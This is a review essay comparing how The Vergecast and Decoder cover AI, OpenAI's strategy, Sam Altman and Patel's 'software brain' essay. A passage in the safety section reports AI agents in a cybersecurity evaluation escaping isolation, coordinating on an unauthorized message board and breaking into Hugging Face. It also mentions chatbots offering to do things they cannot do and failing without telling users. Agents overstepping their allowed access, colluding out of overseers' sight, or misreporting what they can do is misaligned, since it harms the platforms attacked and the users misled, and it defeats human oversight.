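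Patel reached the same conclusion, but thought OpenAI was building a phone because its first idea had failed. Altman had hired Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone, and the two had called phones and laptops "legacy devices" in a video. But Patel said an AI system could not replace apps, so any new device would have to run them, because nobody would leave their old phone at home for one that lacked Instagram. He concluded that Ive was "stuck making a new iPhone".

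He also explained why he did not think a chatbot could be the main way of using a phone. Old command-line computers were hard to use because they rejected anything typed incorrectly. A chatbot accepts whatever the user says, so it seems more forgiving, but it will confidently offer to do things it cannot do. Pierce added that it can fail without telling the user.

On the June 12 episode of The Vergecast, Pierce said OpenAI was racing to turn ChatGPT into a platform for other software before Apple could build a decent assistant. With the improved Siri, Apple now seemed to be winning. Patel recalled that OpenAI had let Apple offer ChatGPT to iPhone owners for free, hoping that enough of them would pay for the better version, and said this had never worked out. He thought OpenAI was turning to business customers because it had realized that "there's not money in the consumer market".

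If OpenAI can earn enough from businesses, it may not need to replace the iPhone or Google search. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That figure doesn't separate out OpenAI's share or subtract costs, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI can repay its investors. But AI companies were clearly bringing in a lot of revenue while people still used Google and carried iPhones. OpenAI was also still pursuing consumers, and its Dots agents went on sale to them that autumn.

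### Safety

Patel talks about AI safety less often than about products, and usually while discussing something else. In December 2025, as part of an argument about OpenAI's researchers, he said many had left because they thought Altman was not acting safely enough. He suggested that the "serious mental health crisis" associated with ChatGPT might now be proving them right, but did not discuss particular cases of harm or say what the researchers had warned about. Pierce added that other researchers had left because Mark Zuckerberg and others offered them huge sums.

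Pierce made a fuller argument on May 8, though he said he was partly doing it "for the sake of making the argument". Testimony had shown that OpenAI's board was upset that nobody had told it about ChatGPT before its release. Pierce thought this complaint made sense only in hindsight, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a small research preview and he was sure that nobody there, including Altman, knew how popular it would be.

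Patel replied that Google already had something very similar in its labs. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but the company thought a public chatbot was too dangerous. Instead it gave strange demonstrations, including one in which Sundar Pichai talked to the planet Pluto. The board's job was to keep the technology safe, and OpenAI had released "the one thing the big player in the space wouldn't do" without asking the board. Pierce accepted the point but still thought OpenAI had not expected anyone to care, and on balance Patel agreed.

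Patel gave up this argument too easily. The directors had reason to want to know about ChatGPT even if they did not foresee its success. They were responsible for safety, and a larger company had held back a similar product because of the risks. Those reasons matter much more than how many people OpenAI expected to use it.

The story also shows how a company can lose its lead by being cautious, which has kept happening since. In December, Pierce said people were using ChatGPT less after OpenAI added safeguards and made it less eager to flatter them. He called this the industry's "engagement trap". In June 2026 the hosts discussed Claude Fable, a version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with guardrails that stopped it from answering some questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's attempts to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also interfered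 with some researchers' work. Users complained immediately, and Pierce said Anthropic had already begun to loosen the restrictions.

Pierce, who led this discussion, called it the most obvious AI story ever, in which a company tries to be safe, its customers get angry and it makes the product less safe. He joked that everyone would have Mythos within a week. The retreat did not surprise Patel, who was more interested in the politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk, and he thought complaints about its guardrails could worsen its position with the Trump administration. The hosts noted that anyone Claude turned away could ask another company's model.

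Anthropic did not give way as completely as Pierce predicted. In November 2026 it still required organizations to apply for Mythos and sold Fable, with strong safeguards, to everyone else, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Patel usually complains that agents cannot do what their makers promise, but this also leaves out the danger from agents that do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

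## How The Vergecast differs from Decoder

Patel makes many of the same arguments about AI on Decoder, but there he is usually interviewing someone who runs a company. The show began around 2020 and released nearly 100 episodes in 2025. Chief executives appear on Mondays. In other episodes, Patel discusses a subject with a reporter or an expert, and he occasionally delivers an essay alone. The Verge's list of guests from late 2025 includes IBM's Arvind Krishna, who said there was no AI bubble, and Ring's Jamie Siminoff, who thinks AI can reduce crime.

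Patel asks every chief executive the same two "Decoder questions" about how the company is structured and how they make decisions. In The Verge's *All chaos and panic* (2025), a listener-mail episode from December 18, he said he wanted to learn something over the years instead of just following the news. He did not mean them as trick questions, but some guests have no answer, and others avoid describing the structure because it is a touchy subject inside the company. Patel claims he can tell 80 percent of a company's problems from its structure, and he is writing a book based on the answers.

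Decoder guests do not see the questions beforehand, choose the topics or approve their answers afterwards. In The Verge's *How to win — or lose — Decoder* (April 30, 2026), Patel called the show "a game you can win", and he thought Sarah Personette, who runs the news company Puck, had lost badly. Executives come anyway, he said, because their own employees ignore company emails and take an outside interview more seriously.

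### A colleague or a guest

On the Friday Vergecast, Patel argues with Pierce, who works for him, though this rarely seems to hold Pierce back. Pierce has no AI company to defend, so he loses nothing by conceding a point. A chief executive on Decoder knows far more than Patel about the company, but has every reason to protect it. Patel told Pierce outright that language is not intelligence, but raised the idea with Sundar Pichai on Decoder as a question. Patel says Pichai's reaction was "why are you doing this to me?"

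Patel also talks with colleagues on Decoder. In The Verge's *The AI industry's existential race for profits* (2026), his guest Hayden Field, the site's senior AI reporter, discussed whether OpenAI and Anthropic could become profitable. The 2023 emergency episode about OpenAI ran on both shows' feeds. Patel also answers listeners in some episodes of both shows. In The Verge's *Vergecast, 2026 edition* (2026), he offered to devote a Decoder episode to any plumbing company that could survive on advertising.

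Decoder takes more preparation than The Vergecast. Its own producers book guests well in advance, and Patel brings his two fixed questions. The Vergecast's Friday hosts choose their stories and have clips ready, but The Verge describes them as people who "hang out and make sense of" the week's news. The looser format lets Pierce try out an argument he may not believe, as he did in May when he defended OpenAI's failure to tell its board about ChatGPT.

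The Verge publishes transcripts of Decoder interviews, lightly edited for length and clarity. For a Friday episode of The Vergecast, it publishes only a short post with links. Anyone quoting The Vergecast therefore has to work from the recording or a machine transcript, and Patel's passing remarks can look more considered in writing than they were.

Patel gives opinions on both shows. On April 30 he said he would not take a side in a debate program because his job was to ask questions, not to "advocate positions". Earlier in the same episode he called the idea that AGI was already here "pure nonsense" and said consumer AI products plainly could not do what their makers had promised. He seems to regard this as reviewing, since The Verge tests the products and he is willing to tell an executive that they are bad.

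On The Vergecast, Patel will also question whether a company should make a product at all. In July, he discussed a device that everyone thinks is the next big thing but that would have to invade people's privacy. "There's an incredible argument for, nope, you shouldn't do that," he said (Willison, 2026).

The two shows also have different audiences. Decoder's listeners are interested in business, and Patel told them in April that companies had found real uses for AI, such as automating marketing. The Verge mostly covers consumer technology, and he saw no AI product that ordinary people loved. So he could be more positive about AI on Decoder without changing his mind about ChatGPT.

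### The Altman profile on both shows

In April 2026, both shows covered The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman. In its post for the April 10 Vergecast episode, The Verge promised a discussion of "OpenAI, the profile, Altman, and everything. Eventually," and the hosts talked about their own projects first. On Decoder, Patel devoted a whole interview to the subject with Ronan Farrow, who had spent 18 months on the article with Andrew Marantz.

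Most of Patel's questions in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's "unconstrained" relationship with the truth* were about Altman's character. One source had told the reporters that Altman badly wants to be liked but hardly cares what happens when he deceives people. Patel said he had read that sentence 500 times and could not imagine both traits in one person. He asked how Altman managed it, whether Altman had changed over the 18 months, and whether Altman ever doubted that the technology would become AGI.

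Farrow said that Altman now talks about the problem more openly, puts it down to a wish to please people and avoid conflict, and says he has at least partly moved past it. Some of Altman's own investors disagree. Farrow also gave specific evidence:

- The directors who left after firing Altman had demanded an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out but reported only orally, and all the public ever saw was an OpenAI press release of about 800 words.
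- Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.
- One director apparently wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but the record shows an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account.
- OpenAI reaffirmed an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft on the same day that it announced a deal with Amazon. People at Microsoft told the reporters that OpenAI could not honor both.

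This is much better evidence than two hosts can offer after reading an article. On The Vergecast in May, Patel was still complaining that the board had never shown why it fired Altman. Farrow's account suggests that the public knew so little, even after an investigation, partly because nobody wrote the findings down.

Farrow was careful about what he could prove, and usually said where OpenAI or Altman disagreed. Patel was also careful about Altman's honesty, and wrote in the introduction that Altman had a "reported tendency" to lie. But he was much firmer about AI products. When The Verge asks whether an AI product does what it is supposed to do today, he said, "in many, many cases, the answer is no". Farrow agreed that this was the right question, and brought up Altman's promotion of the story that ChatGPT had cured a dog's cancer. Farrow said that researchers had done the work, and that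 the chatbot had helped the owner guide them.

The interview's one disadvantage is that Altman was not there and Patel largely accepted Farrow's account, so the only defense of Altman came from the reporter who had investigated him. Decoder is still the better place to start for a listener who wants to know what Altman did.

### Software brain

Patel's best-known statement about AI in 2026 was his essay *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, which he released on Decoder on April 23 as audio, video and a written article. It tries to explain why the technology industry is so excited about AI while the public likes it less and less. His answer is "software brain", the habit of seeing the world as "a series of databases that can be controlled with structured language", meaning code.

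Patel grants that this is a powerful way to think. Zillow is a database of houses, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and The Verge's website is a database of stories. He says the mistake is thinking that whoever controls the database controls the world. His example is DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the US government, which took over federal databases and then found they did not match reality. People who run databases normally correct the data when this happens. Patel says the AI industry instead wants people to change their lives to fit the database.

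Patel then compares law to programming. Both use formal language to make things happen, and lawyers reuse old cases much as programmers reuse old code. But nobody can reliably predict the result of a case by applying a statute to the facts, because there is always another side to argue. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, had come on Decoder to propose fully automated arbitration. She told Patel that people would accept a worse result as fairer if they felt the system had listened to them. Patel did not know whether she was right, but he called the proposal pure software brain.

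Patel thinks AI suits business much better than private life because so much of business already consists of repeatedly collecting data, analyzing it and acting on it. He has automated the lights, shades and heating in his own house, but Apple, Google and Amazon have failed for more than a decade to interest most people in doing the same. He says "computers should adapt to people," who keep their messages, work calendars and exercise records in separate systems and feel watched when asked to connect them.

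This is why he rejects Altman's suggestion that AI needs better marketing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so people were judging something they knew. Patel cites an NBC News poll in which AI was less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, although nearly two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month. In a Gallup poll of Gen Z, the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27 to 18 percent in a year, and the share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent.

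The essay is more convincing about why programmers love AI than about why other people don't. The polls show that many people who use AI dislike it, but they don't show that software brain is the reason. Patel mentions other causes, including job losses, surveillance and the flood of poor AI-made content. Someone who fears for their job may dislike AI even if they have never been asked to connect a calendar to it.

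Patel's own later remarks also make the title hard to accept, because they suggest that people may want automation if someone else sets it up. In June he praised a Siri that could search users' data without requiring them to organize it, and he thought it normal for a traveler to want an agent to make the arrangements.

The essay impressed people who work with software. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the term "a tidy two-word encapsulation of a sprawling worldview". Willison (2026) called the essay "a superb piece of commentary" in a blog post named after it, *The people do not yearn for automation*.

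Much of the solo essay was familiar to Vergecast listeners because Patel had been trying out the idea there for several episodes. On April 17, six days before the essay, he and Pierce discussed the gap between what AI companies call inevitable and what people want, along with the attacks on Altman's home. The DoorDash problem, which both shows covered in November 2025, already depended on seeing a service company as a database. Riley's essay went in the other direction, since it started with a Decoder interview. In the solo essay, Patel could take the argument in order from definition to conclusion without Pierce interrupting to ask whether someone might simply build a better product.

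In September 2026, Patel said on Decoder that ten years earlier he would have written these pieces as columns (Roush, 2026, *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast*). He said a written column no longer has much effect, so "you have to stare at the camera and do it". He made time for this one because AI was so good at writing software, and he thought the hype ignored "the lack of verifiability in every domain except software". A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for a legal argument or a marketing plan.

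"That's getting a little blurry now," he added. This is a substantial concession because it weakens the distinction he had drawn between software and everything else. The computer-checked mathematics of that autumn weakened it further, but has less effect on his argument about private life, since a proof checker can't verify whether a family had a good holiday.

### What listeners objected to

At the end of 2025, many listeners who complained about Decoder's AI coverage said it was too soft, especially when Alex Heath and Casey Newton hosted while Patel was away. Patel replied that ignoring the industry would not make it go away. By April 2026, more listeners were complaining that he was too critical and had missed how much people now used AI at work. He partly agreed and said he wanted more guests who used AI to run their businesses.

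These letters are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks. AInauten's *Why the current tech backlash feels different*, a short commentary on a later listener-mail episode, points out that Decoder's audience knows an unusual amount about technology.

A listener named Brendan G, who trains people for media interviews, criticized Patel's interview with Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman. Grammarly had included an AI imitation of Patel in its product without asking him. Brendan thought Patel sounded angry and seemed to have a personal grudge, which only made Mehrotra look reasonable. Patel answered that he had felt intensity, not anger. He said he had let the story be about himself because many artists would like to ask a chief executive how much they will be paid, and few get the chance.

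Another listener, Chris, objected to both shows. He thought their "AI polling is bad" routine paid too little attention to the already obvious harm of people no longer being able to trust images or video. Patel replied that he would keep asking whether the technology works and bringing up the polls. He said Uber had survived years of political opposition because people liked the product, and consumer AI had nothing that good. This did not answer Chris's complaint, because fake videos do harm when the technology works well enough to make them convincing, and a reviewer who mainly asks whether a product keeps its promises can easily miss that.
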